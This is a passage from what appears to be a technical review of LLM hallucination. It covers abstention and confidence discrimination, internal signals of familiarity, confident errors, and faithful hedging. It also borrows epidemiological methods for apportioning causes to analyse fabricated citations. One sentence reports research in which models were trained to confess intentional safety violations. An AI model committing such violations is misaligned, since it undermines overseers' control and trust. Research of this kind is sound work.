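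The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows three invented models that each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. All three are perfectly calibrated.

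| Confidence | AUROC | Right answers left after withholding those below 50% | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 0.50 | 60 | 40 |
| 90% on half the questions, 30% on the other half | 0.81 | 45 | 5 |
| 100% on 60 questions, 0% on the other 40 | 1.00 | 60 | 0 |

The second model is the most realistic. It can avoid most of its errors by abstaining, but it also loses a quarter of its right answers.

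### The cost of abstaining

In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC for realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, asked each question several times and measured how much the meaning of the answers varied. Their method averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

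To estimate the downside of this, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, of which 25% were wrong. They gave right answers higher confidence on average and adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect. Then they raised the confidence needed to answer until wrong answers made up only 5% of all questions, which meant dropping 80% of the errors. The first row of the table follows from arithmetic alone, because a model with no discrimination gives right and wrong answers the same confidence on average and so has to drop 80% of all its answers to drop 80% of its errors.

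| AUROC | Right answers lost when errors fall from 25% to 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80% |
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or higher | less than 5% |

Suppose a model with an AUROC of 0.71 gets 1,000 questions. If it answers them all, it gets 750 right and 250 wrong. If it withholds its least confident answers until errors fall to 5% of all questions, it gives 360 right answers and 50 wrong ones and abstains on the other 590. About 12% of the answers it still gives are wrong. With the same simulated scores, reducing errors to 5% of the answers given would mean withholding more than 95% of the right ones. This figure depends heavily on how many wrong answers have very high confidence, which was assumed in the simulation, not measured.

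Some newer models seem to do better than the simulation. The two-answer consistency check removed about two-thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and about 14% of its right answers. In the simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, removing that share of errors would also remove nearly 40% of the right answers. GPT-5 did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro, but Grok 4 lost 27% of its right answers for a similar reduction in errors. Gemini 4 Carbon's low error share and fairly high accuracy on AA-Omniscience suggest that it is also good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, although the leaderboard doesn't show how many right answers it withheld.

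Asking a model to assess its own knowledge can cost more. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested this approach on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, using 817 multiple-choice questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Each model listed the information it needed, rated its confidence in each item, and answered only if the average rating was at least 0.9. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 8.9% with this method.

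However, about 69% of the abstentions withheld a right answer. If the models had abstained at random, that figure would have been about 87%, so the ratings carried some information but not much. The models lost about two right answers for every error they avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

### Signals of familiarity inside models

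A model's internal activity may contain information that its answers don't reveal. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such information in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, using sparse autoencoders to split this activity into simpler components. A film, city, song or basketball player counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

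Some components were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the "unknown" components responded to the invented film "20 Angry Men" but not to the real "12 Angry Men". When the researchers amplified this component in the smaller chat model, it declined nearly all of a set of questions about unknown names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the component, refusals became much rarer. The effects were weaker in the larger model.

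These interventions show that the signal affects whether the model answers. The researchers found the components in the base model, so fine-tuning seems to have linked an existing signal of unfamiliarity to declining to answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, some internal features make the model reply that it lacks the information. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which switch off this default. The model therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about the unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed fairly consistently that Batkin played chess.

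The mechanism can also fail without interference. When the model was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the default refusal, even though the model apparently couldn't recall any of his papers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the mechanism for recognizing a name appears to be separate from the one that retrieves facts about it, so a model can recognize a name without being able to retrieve those facts. This account is probably incomplete, because Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of a model's computation even on short prompts.

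*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured how far recognition and accuracy can diverge in four small Polish models. It tested them on 504 names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A third were famous, a third real but obscure, and a third invented. Before the models generated any text, their internal activity separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. It separated famous names from obscure real ones just as well, so the models weren't merely reacting to odd spellings.

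Even the smallest model had this signal, but its answers were not fully correct for any of the 42 famous athletes. The largest model's answers were fully correct for 19, or 33 under more lenient marking. Internal activity was much less reliable at separating right answers about famous athletes from wrong ones. Ferrando and colleagues similarly found that a component linked to uncertainty in Gemma predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.73.

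The Polish models also made almost no use of their internal information about which names were unfamiliar. Brzezinka checked 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, and found two refusals and one hedged answer. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer and didn't mention abstaining, which may have encouraged the models to guess.

### Confident errors about familiar subjects

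Recognizing a name doesn't help when the model has learned a lot about the subject and still gets the answer wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together, and the same association helps the model correctly answer where he studied. When a model invents a birthplace for the little-known Brenda Johnston, it has no such association to draw on.

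The researchers gave 12,293 factual prompts to Llama 3 8B. For each error, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its prediction changed. A large change meant that the error depended on associations with that name. These association-driven errors looked much like correct recall inside the model:

| | Errors without a strong association | Association-driven errors |
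|---|---|---|
| AUROC of existing detection methods | 0.86–0.93 | 0.48–0.69 |
| Refusals after training the model to decline such errors | 82% | 33% |

Part of the resemblance comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. They classed an error as association-driven if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, so these errors were bound to resemble correct answers in that respect. But two other interventions, which didn't use the sorting rule, also showed similar processing. The poor results of refusal training suggest the resemblance matters in practice.

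Association-driven errors made up 16% of all errors in the study, but about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects. Users probably ask about popular subjects more often than obscure ones, so a test that uses mainly obscure names could make abstention look more effective than it would be in ordinary use.

A model can also be confident in a wrong answer even though it has learned the right one. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) took questions that three models consistently answered correctly and reworded the prompts until the models made mistakes. The models made 9% to 43% of these mistakes with high certainty, depending on the model and setup. Existing remedies did disproportionately badly on these high-certainty mistakes. A detector trained specifically for them outperformed general methods by only 1% to 5%.

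Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied how models lose the right answer during computation. In many of the failures they examined, they could read the first token of the right answer from the middle layers, but the model output a different token. Raising the right token's support to the level typical of successful answers fixed the first token in most failures for most of the models, but most of the full answers remained wrong.

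The researchers had to know the right answer to do this. The experiment shows that the model contained some evidence for the right answer, but not that anything inside the model could have distinguished that answer from other plausible ones.

### Is the signal unused or too weak?

Classifiers may do well on the HaluEval dataset by learning how ChatGPT phrases falsehoods, since ChatGPT generated the answers in it. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA for simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, reached 0.98 on HaluEval by comparing only the wording of true and false answers.

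Hussain and Kantarcioglu then compared 22 detection methods. On a dataset that didn't allow this shortcut, two classifiers trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of about 0.9, while all the methods that needed no labels scored close to chance. On another dataset, where models answered from retrieved documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. A detector that works on one kind of question may therefore be useless on another.

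This evidence can be read in two ways. OpenAI argues that training and evaluation reward guessing, which implies that models could abstain more sensibly if developers rewarded them for it. Yona and colleagues suspect that models often lack the information to separate truths from errors, in which case better rewards would mostly make them give up right answers to avoid wrong ones.

OpenAI's view fits the Polish models, which recognized that names were unfamiliar but answered anyway. It also fits the experiments in which rewarding abstentions more than errors greatly reduced guessing. Yona and colleagues themselves cite growing evidence that base models have well-calibrated confidence signals and that post-training damages these signals.

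As evidence for the other view, Yona and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess misbehaviour. The models learned to admit intentional safety violations, but this did not extend to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues conclude that training cannot make a model report an error that it does not represent internally. This plausibly explains confident errors, but it can't explain every hallucination. GPT-4, for example, recognized most of its own snowballing errors when researchers asked about them separately.

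Each view seems right about a different kind of error. When a prompt contains an unfamiliar name, the signal is strong and the main problem is that the model doesn't act on it, so better rewards should help a lot. When a false answer comes from a strong association with a familiar subject, the signal is weak, and correcting the answer requires the right fact, a search tool or an outside check.

Most of the studies of internal activity used small models. Larger models have learned more facts, so a bigger share of their remaining errors may concern familiar subjects, where abstention works worst. A developer could test a current model by training a classifier to predict its errors from its internal activity, then comparing abstention based on the classifier with the model's own abstentions. If using the classifier lost far fewer right answers for the same reduction in errors, the model would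 not be using information it already had.

### Expressing uncertainty instead of abstaining

Yona and colleagues propose that a model should give its uncertain answers but say how uncertain it is. Suppose a model has 100 answers, each with 60% confidence, and is well calibrated, so 60 are right. Abstaining avoids the 40 errors but loses the 60 right answers. Hedging keeps the right answers and attaches a warning to the errors. The proposal counts only confident errors as hallucinations, so none of the 40 would count.

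The aim is for the wording to match the model's own confidence in each claim, which Yona and colleagues call faithful uncertainty. They define two quantities:

confidence in a claim = 1 − share of repeated answers that contradict it

faithfulness = 1 − average gap between that confidence and the confidence the wording conveys

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times when a bridge opened, and four of the answers contradict "1931". The model's confidence in 1931 is then 0.6. A reader who sees "The bridge opened in 1931" may think the claim is 95% likely to be true. The gap between 0.95 and 0.6 is 0.35, so the sentence's faithfulness is 0.65. If "I think it was 1931, but I'm not sure" conveys 60% confidence, there is no gap and its faithfulness is 1.

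Yona and colleagues prefer a version of the score that gives equal weight to each level of confidence, so that a model can't score well just because it is usually confident. A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores 0.5 on this version. Leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7.

Models can learn to express their uncertainty more faithfully. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to attach a confidence score to each sentence and rewarded scores that matched how consistently the model repeated the claim. Unlike the rewards for stated confidence described earlier, this reward didn't depend only on whether the answer was true. The model also predicted how faithful its scores were, and the training gave extra weight to good responses when that prediction was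 accurate. A second model then turned the scores into ordinary phrases.

This method improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning without reducing accuracy. In human evaluations, its wording beat the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average. Liu and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on ten tasks, so the improvement wasn't limited to the questions used in training. Gal Yona, one of Liu's colleagues on the study, also helped write the proposal.

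Confidence can also help an agent decide when to search. A low score then means spending time on a search rather than losing a right answer, so imperfect discrimination matters less. Yona and colleagues report that current search agents often look up things they don't need to, and that tests which score only the final answer don't penalize this.

One objection is that users prefer decisive answers and tire of a chatbot that qualifies everything. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can mark just the doubtful date or line of code. That would make the hedges less annoying, but a company might still lose customers to a rival whose chatbot sounds more confident. Other critics worry that the proposal would divert effort from teaching models more facts, or from finding better signals of truth inside them. Yona and colleagues consider both worthwhile but doubt that a single internal signal of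 truth covers all obscure facts.

More seriously, faithful wording can still mislead. A model that repeats the same popular myth every time has high confidence by this definition, so faithful wording requires it to state the myth without a hedge. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge will fix them. Like abstention, the proposal therefore does little about common falsehoods.

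Models might also learn to hedge for the wrong reasons. Yona and colleagues warn that a model could adopt a simple rule, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, instead of using its own confidence. Fixed training examples make this more likely, because an "I'm not sure" that matched what the model knew when a developer wrote the example may be wrong once the model has learned the fact. A developer could test for this by teaching a model the answers to questions about some rare names and checking whether it stops hedging on those questions but still hedges on similar ones.

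Like the rewards for stated confidence, hedging doesn't by itself reduce the number of false statements. It helps only if users read the warning and check the answer.

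## Measuring joint effects and dividing responsibility

Each candidate cause of hallucination has now been tested separately, but many of the results depended on a second cause. For example, not knowing a fact does little harm in a model that abstains, and asking for citations does much more harm with post-trained models than with most base models. Developers will still want to know how much each cause contributes. Epidemiologists have faced the same question about smoking and asbestos, and the percentages they assign to each cause don't have to add up to 100.

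### Why excess fractions can sum to 164%

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, use lung cancer risks from a 1986 study in Telemark, Norway:

| | No asbestos exposure | Asbestos exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.12% | 0.67% |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.51% |

Consider 10,000 people with both exposures, of whom 451 get lung cancer. If the same people had never smoked, only 67 would have got it, so 384 cases, or 85%, would not have occurred without smoking. If they had smoked but avoided asbestos, 95 would have got it, so 356 cases, or 79%, would not have occurred without asbestos. These percentages are excess fractions. For people with both exposures, the formula is:

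excess fraction of a cause = (risk with both causes − risk with only the other cause) / risk with both causes

The two fractions sum to 164%, and this is not a mistake. With neither exposure there would still have been 12 cases, so avoiding both prevents 439. Adding the separate figures gives 740 prevented cases, which is 301 too many. The simplest explanation is that 301 people got cancer only because they had both exposures. Removing either one would have saved them, so they count once for smoking and again for asbestos. (All this assumes that the four groups differed in nothing else that affects lung cancer.)

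Sums above 100% are common when a disease has several known causes. Only the fraction for a single cause, or for all the causes together, has to stay below 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* lists five risk factors for death from oesophageal cancer, from smoking (39.1%) to chewing tobacco (7.3%), whose fractions sum to 115.8%. The paper treats 100% as the maximum for such a sum and objects that the total leaves no room for other causes, but other causes may well contribute to the same deaths.

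The opposite error is to attribute whatever a known cause doesn't account for to unknown causes alone. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes how people have concluded that 75% of breast cancer has no known cause because the main risk factors have an attributable fraction of about 25%. But unknown causes may also have been necessary for the 25%, and known causes may have contributed to the 75%.

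The same caution applies to hallucination. GPT-5-mini got 76.7% of SimpleQA questions wrong when the prompt told it to guess if unsure, and 20.8% wrong without that instruction. The instruction therefore had an excess fraction of 73%. A perfect search tool would have prevented nearly all of the errors made with the instruction, so lack of retrieval had an excess fraction close to 100%. Someone who saw only the 73% figure might wrongly conclude that retrieval could prevent at most the other 27%.

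An excess fraction can also understate a cause's role. Suppose a chatbot has learned a popular falsehood in training and also retrieves a web page that repeats it. Correcting either source alone would not prevent the error, so the error counts towards neither excess fraction. The epidemiologists Greenland and Robins therefore distinguished excess cases, which would not have occurred without the cause, from etiologic cases, to which the cause contributed.

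Sometimes the fractions of cases attributed to separate causes don't add up because they were miscalculated. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two exposures that nobody has together. One affects 20% of people and doubles their risk, and the other affects 30% and triples theirs. The paper calculates fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%, which sum to 54.2%, although the exposures together account for only 44.5% of cases. The sum is too high because each calculation leaves the other exposure's extra cases out of the total, though the paper presents the mismatch as a general property of such fractions. If 10,000 people have a baseline risk of 1%, there are 180 cases, including 20 added by the first exposure and 60 by the second. The fractions are then 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up correctly.

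### Measuring the interaction

Smoking alone raises the risk of lung cancer by 0.83 percentage points and asbestos alone by 0.55, so we might expect both together to raise it by 1.38. In fact they raise it by 4.39. The difference is the interaction:

interaction = risk with both − risk with smoking only − risk with asbestos only + risk with neither

This gives 4.51 − 0.95 − 0.67 + 0.12 = 3.01 percentage points, the same 301 cases per 10,000 that the excess fractions counted twice.

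Researchers can also ask whether the effects multiply. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, use the same study with slightly different rounding. Smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1. If the effects multiplied, both together would raise the risk about 53-fold, but the actual increase is 41-fold. The interaction is therefore positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale. VanderWeele and Knol note that if two causes both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of these scales. So saying that two causes of hallucination interact tells us little unless we also name the scale.

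For prevention, the additive scale, which compares differences in risk, is usually the right one. Removing asbestos lowers a smoker's risk by 3.56 percentage points and a non-smoker's by 0.55, so a limited budget should go to smokers' homes first. Comparing ratios would put non-smokers' homes first, because asbestos multiplies a smoker's risk by 4.7 and a non-smoker's by 5.6. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, trace the argument for the additive scale to earlier papers, which argued that the harm a decision does depends on how many cases it produces or prevents. The same argument applies to false answers, at least when they do about equal harm.

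### Post-training and the request for citations

Naboulsi's study of invented references has the same structure, with post-training and a request for citations in place of smoking and asbestos. The fabrication rate was 9.04% in base models without the request and 0.77% with it. In post-trained models it was 34.18% without the request and 73.70% with it.

Among answers from post-trained models to users who asked for citations, the excess fraction is (73.70 − 0.77) / 73.70, or 99%, for post-training and (73.70 − 34.18) / 73.70, or 54%, for the request. These sum to 153%. The interaction is 47.8 percentage points, which is large even compared with the highest of the four rates.

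These figures depend on which models the study included and how it checked references:

| Analysis | Excess fraction of post-training | Excess fraction of the request | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve models | 99% | 54% | 47.8 points |
| Fifteen models | 87% | 53% | 41.5 points |
| Twelve models, checked as first registered | 99% | 45% | 33.5 points |

The fraction for post-training fell to 87% mainly because one of the three added models was a base model that fabricated more when asked for citations. With only four base models in the comparison, one unusual model can change the result a lot.

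The interaction was much less stable on the ratio scale. Naboulsi's regression expresses it as an odds ratio, which fell from 102 with twelve models to 6.75 with fifteen, while the interaction in percentage points fell by only about an eighth. The first odds ratio was so large because three base models almost never fabricated when asked for citations, and dividing by a rate near zero gives a huge result. Reporting a hundredfold interaction would have been accurate for the twelve models but badly misleading about what to expect from the next model.

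The 99% also doesn't mean that post-training alone produces these errors, or that a developer should release base models, which had low error rates largely because they seldom cited anything.

Removing post-training prevents 99% of the fabrications, but removing both post-training and the request prevents only 88%, because base models fabricate more without the request than with it. Smoking and asbestos don't show this pattern, and it later complicates attempts to divide responsibility.

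### The same cause in a different population

So far the excess fractions apply only where both causes are present. In practice some users ask for citations and others don't. For post-trained models, if p is the share of users who ask, the request's excess fraction across all answers is:

p × (73.70 − 34.18) / [34.18 + p × (73.70 − 34.18)]

The table shows the result, along with the excess fraction of post-training for the same mix of users.

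| Users who ask for citations | Answers with an invented reference | Excess fraction of the request | Excess fraction of post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 19% | 82% |
| 50% | 54% | 37% | 91% |
| 80% | 66% | 48% | 96% |

A request for citations accounts for 19% of fabrications on one website and 48% on another, even if both run the same model. The fraction for post-training also rises from 82% to 96%, with no change in the training. As Rothman and Greenland explain, the strength of a component cause depends on how common the causes it acts with are. A company that compared these percentages before and after the start of a school year, when many students begin asking for sources, might think that its training had got worse.

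The four rates don't have this problem, provided the questions stay the same. Anyone who knows the rates can calculate the fractions for their own users, but they can't convert a published fraction alone for a different mix.

### When dividing responsibility makes sense

If the fractions overlap, a better method won't necessarily give each cause its proper share. Lewontin (2006) argues in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, that often no such share exists. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact to produce a single event, we can't say how much of it each one caused.

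*Apportioning causal responsibility*, an essay from 1988 (Sober, 2010), begins with a question that does make sense, whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Physicists can calculate each force without knowing the other, using Newton's law and the masses for gravity, and Coulomb's law and the charges for electricity. The forces add, so if both pull the particle downwards and gravity pulls twice as hard, gravity supplies two-thirds of the acceleration.

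The causes of invented references interact. The request lowers the rate by 8.3 percentage points in base models but raises it by 39.5 in post-trained ones, so its effect depends on whether the model has been post-trained.

Scientists have often got around the difficulty by dividing up variation instead. They ask how much of the variation in height within a population is associated with genetic differences, rather than how much of one person's height comes from genes. The geneticist Lewontin objects that this answers a different question, and that the answer holds only for the population where it was measured. A trait can be entirely heritable in a population today and still change completely when the environment changes.

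The citation rates illustrate his point. If we weight the four rates equally, post-training accounts for 75% of the variation among them, the request for 8% and the interaction for 18% (figures are rounded). But nearly all public chatbots run on post-trained models, and among those models post-training accounts for none of the variation and the request for all of it.

Lewontin also warns that removing a source of variation can increase the total. In this case, if every user asked for citations, differences between prompts would disappear, but the variation among the remaining rates would be 65% larger, because base and post-trained models differ most when users ask for them.

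This is a reason for caution about some figures from earlier studies. In the comparison of financial agents, for example, the harness accounted for more of the variation in one kind of unsupported claim than the model did. If the three models had differed more from one another, or the three harnesses had differed less, the model could have accounted for more.

Lewontin allows one exception. If two causes add, so that each has the same effect regardless of the other, their effects don't depend on the population's mix. Researchers sometimes assume that causes add because the assumption is simple, or because they found little interaction in a narrow range of conditions, but Lewontin rejects both reasons. For instance, a study that tested only cautious models might find almost no interaction between missing knowledge and search, because those models would make few errors either way.

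Later work has mostly supported the critique. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, writes that it is widely accepted that neither genes nor environment deserves special credit in a single case, but allows that one may be responsible for more variation across a population. In a related paper, Northcott argues that analysis of variance, the standard technique, is poorly suited to measuring even that.

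### A rule whose shares sum to 100%

If a worker with lung cancer had both exposures, a court or insurer may have to decide how much of the compensation each company pays. Luo and colleagues propose sorting the possible patients by what would have happened to them under other circumstances, then assigning shares to each group.

The four risks don't determine the size of every group, because nobody can observe the same person both as a smoker and as a nonsmoker. The last two columns below show the two most extreme ways 451 cases could divide.

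| Kind of case | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share | Cases, if nobody is in the "either" group | Cases, if that group is as large as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed both exposures | 50% | 50% | 301 | 356 |
| Needed only smoking | 100% | 0% | 83 | 28 |
| Needed only asbestos | 0% | 100% | 55 | 0 |
| Either exposure was enough | 50% | 50% | 0 | 55 |
| Would have occurred anyway | 0% | 0% | 12 | 12 |

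In both columns, smoking gets the equivalent of 233.5 cases. Moving people into the "either" group also changes the other groups, and the changes cancel out. The share can therefore be calculated from the four risks alone:

smoking's share = (risk with both + risk with smoking only − risk with asbestos only − risk with neither) / (2 × risk with both)

Smoking's share is 52%. Swapping smoking and asbestos in the formula gives 46% for asbestos, and the remaining 3% would have occurred anyway (the figures sum to 100% before rounding).

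Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures*, went further by using a second health outcome to estimate the groups. They estimated that about 71% of patients (320 of 451) needed both exposures to become ill. The paper's text assigns the larger share of responsibility to asbestos, but its table supports the opposite, so the two labels seem to be swapped.

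The 50–50 split for people who needed both exposures is a choice, and no data could confirm it. Luo and colleagues try other rules on the same four risks:

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split between active causes | 52% | 46% | 3% |
| More weight on the person's own vulnerability | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| More weight on smoking | 61–62% | 35–36% | 2% |
| More weight on asbestos at work | 40–41% | 56–57% | 2% |

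Smoking or asbestos can get the larger share of responsibility, depending on the rule. The last two rows contain ranges because the unknown group sizes don't cancel under those rules.

Shares that add up to 100% can also mislead. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* criticizes the Global Burden of Disease study for assigning each unit of lost health to a single cause. This makes the causes look independent, as if removing one would reduce the losses by exactly its share. Smoking's share under the first rule is 52%, but avoiding smoking would prevent 85% of the cases among people with both exposures. A developer who labelled every hallucination with one cause and judged fixes by the resulting shares would underestimate many of them in the same way.

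### Applying the rule to invented citations

With the four citation rates, the first rule gives post-training 67% of the responsibility, the request 21% and other causes 12%. But the formula assumes that neither factor ever prevents the outcome, and the request must have prevented some fabrications, because it lowered the average rate in base models from 9.04% to 0.77%.

Under the rule, the 12% represents fabrications that would occur with or without either factor. But only 0.77% of base-model answers contained an invented reference when users asked for citations, so at most about 1% of the 73.70% could be of that kind, and the rest of the 12% has no clear meaning.

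A common alternative is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Each cause's share is the average change it makes when the causes are added one at a time, in every possible order.

| Order | Change from post-training | Change from the request |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training first | +25.1 points | +39.5 points |
| Request first | +72.9 points | −8.3 points |
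| Average | +49.0 points | +15.6 points |

Dividing the averages by 73.70 gives 67% and 21%, and the base rate of 9.04% accounts for the other 12%. Luo and colleagues' rule always gives the same shares when there are two causes. The Shapley split doesn't need the assumption that neither cause ever prevents a hallucination, because it isn't a claim about individual cases. It is a bookkeeping convention that gives equal weight to both orders of adding the causes, even though developers always train the model before a user asks it anything.

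A convention like this can be useful when a budget or a report needs figures that sum to 100%. But the request's 21% doesn't predict the effect of any change a developer could make. Dropping the request would prevent 54% of fabrications in post-trained models that get it, but would usually increase fabrication in the three original base models. The average of 15.6 points combines these opposite effects.

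### Causal shares and blame

Legal responsibility can differ greatly from causal shares. Luo and colleagues describe *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, a 2011 UK Supreme Court case about a claimant with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. The claimant had been exposed to asbestos both at work and in the general environment, and the workplace exposure had raised the risk by a factor of only about 1.18, which corresponds to an excess fraction of 15%. The court nevertheless assigned full responsibility to the workplace exposure because it had materially increased the risk.

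This isn't necessarily a mistake about causes, because courts also consider who had a duty to prevent harm and whether a victim could otherwise recover anything. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines what people mean when they say one cause was more important than another, and whether courts could use such comparisons to divide responsibility. "More important" has several meanings, so two people can disagree about which cause was more important while agreeing on all the facts.

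Similarly, users' requests for citations have an excess fraction of 54%, but asking a chatbot for sources is sensible, so users deserve little of the blame. The developer's blame depends on what it knew about fabricated references, what else it could have done and how it described the product to users, and the 99% for post-training measures none of these.

People also tend to credit or blame whatever came last. Luo and colleagues give the example of online advertising, where companies often credit a sale to the last advert the customer clicked, even if an earlier one led the customer to search for the product. A company that records only the final prompt before each hallucination would be just as likely to overlook the role of the model's training.

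### One false answer or many

An excess fraction of 85% describes a group of patients. Any one patient's cancer either would or would not have occurred without smoking, and doctors can't observe which.

Researchers can often rerun a language model on the same question at temperature 0, with and without a request for citations, and see whether the invented reference disappears. In Naboulsi's data, every question went to base and post-trained versions of the same models with both prompts. For each question, we could look up all four outcomes and count how many fabrications needed both factors, a number epidemiologists can only estimate. We could also count how often the request prevented a fabrication, instead of assuming that it never does.

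Researchers making such a count would need to repeat each question with several wordings, because a small change in wording might produce a different answer even at temperature 0. And if a reference disappears when either factor is absent, both were necessary for it, so researchers could not use the count to divide responsibility between them.

### A factorial experiment

Testing one cause at a time can miss an interaction. Suppose an investigator tests two changes separately on base models. Post-training alone raises the fabrication rate from 9.0% to 34.2%, and asking for citations alone lowers it from 9.0% to 0.8%. Adding these effects predicts a rate of 26% with both changes, but the real rate is 74%. The investigator would also wrongly conclude that asking for citations is safe.

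A factorial experiment avoids this by testing every combination. For errors about unlearned facts, it could use invented people, so that the investigator controls exactly what the models have read:

| Factor | Two versions | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The training text includes the person, or it doesn't | Choose half of the people at random for each model |
| Reward | Right-or-wrong, or a three-way reward that scores abstentions above errors | Train separate copies |
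| Search | Off, or on with pages about everyone | Change at test time |
| Prompt | Question only, or a warning that a wrong answer is worse than none | Change at test time |
| Temperature | 0 or 1 | Change at test time |

Five factors with two versions each make 32 combinations, but only the reward needs separate training. Training three copies of a small model with each reward would take six runs, and each copy could then answer questions under every combination of the other four factors. Three copies are useful because two runs with the same reward can differ by chance, and asking more questions doesn't remove that difference.

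If the component causes proposed earlier for unlearned facts are right, errors should be common when the person is missing from the training text, the reward favours guessing and search is off, and much rarer when any one of these changes. If errors stayed common in models with the three-way reward, readiness to answer would matter less than the reward experiments suggest. Those experiments changed the reward for models with existing knowledge, so they couldn't show how the reward's effect varied when researchers added the facts.

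The experiment suggested earlier for invented references, which rewards one copy of the model for the number of references and another for real ones, should also be factorial, with both copies tested with and without a request for citations. The interaction between the reward and the request is more important here than the average effect of either. If the request raised fabrication only in the copy rewarded for the number of references, that would support the idea that rewards are responsible. If it raised fabrication about equally in both, ordinary instruction-following would be a better explanation.

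Estimating an interaction takes a lot of data. With error rates near 30% and 1,000 independent answers in each of four conditions, the 95% confidence interval for a cause's average effect extends about 3 percentage points either way. The interval for the interaction is about twice as wide, extending 6 points either way, so estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect would take four times as many answers. Asking the same questions in every condition usually narrows these intervals, because differences in question difficulty then largely cancel out.

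The number of combinations also grows quickly. Testing two versions of each of the six explanations for hallucination would take 64, and changing the architecture would mean pretraining new models. Investigators can test a subset, but then they can't separate some of the interactions from one another. It makes more sense to start with pairs they already have reason to expect will interact, such as missing knowledge and the reward for abstaining.

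Whatever the design, the investigator should publish the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for every combination. A company whose users mostly ask about obscure subjects could then weight the conditions to match its own users and calculate the excess fractions itself. An average effect for each factor wouldn't be enough for the company to work out what to expect.

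## Choosing mitigations and checking that they worked

The largest cause of hallucination isn't always the best one to change. Genes almost entirely determine who is at risk of disability from phenylketonuria, but doctors prevent the disability by changing the patient's diet. In Naboulsi's study, post-training had an excess fraction of 99% for invented references, but no company will release a chatbot without it. A program that looks up each reference before the user sees it might prevent many of the same errors at a small cost per answer.

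Few fixes remove a cause completely, so most prevent a smaller share of errors than the cause's excess fraction. If a cause has an excess fraction of 80% and the best fix removes it in 10% of cases, the fix prevents about 8% of errors. A fix that removes a smaller cause in 90% of cases prevents about 27% of errors if that cause's excess fraction is 30%. The developer has to weigh this gain against the right answers lost, any new errors, and the extra money and time.

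It also matters who can apply the fix. A hospital that pays for access to a commercial model can't retrain it, but it can add a search tool or change the prompt.

### Fixes and who can apply them

The table matches component causes to fixes. A deployer is an organisation that builds a product on a model, and it may also be the model's developer.

| Component cause | Fix | Who can apply it | Main side effect |
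|---|---|---|---|
| The model has not learned the fact | Add a search tool | Developer or deployer | New errors from irrelevant, outdated or misread pages |
| Training made the model ready to answer when unsure | Reward abstentions above errors | Developer | Lost right answers |
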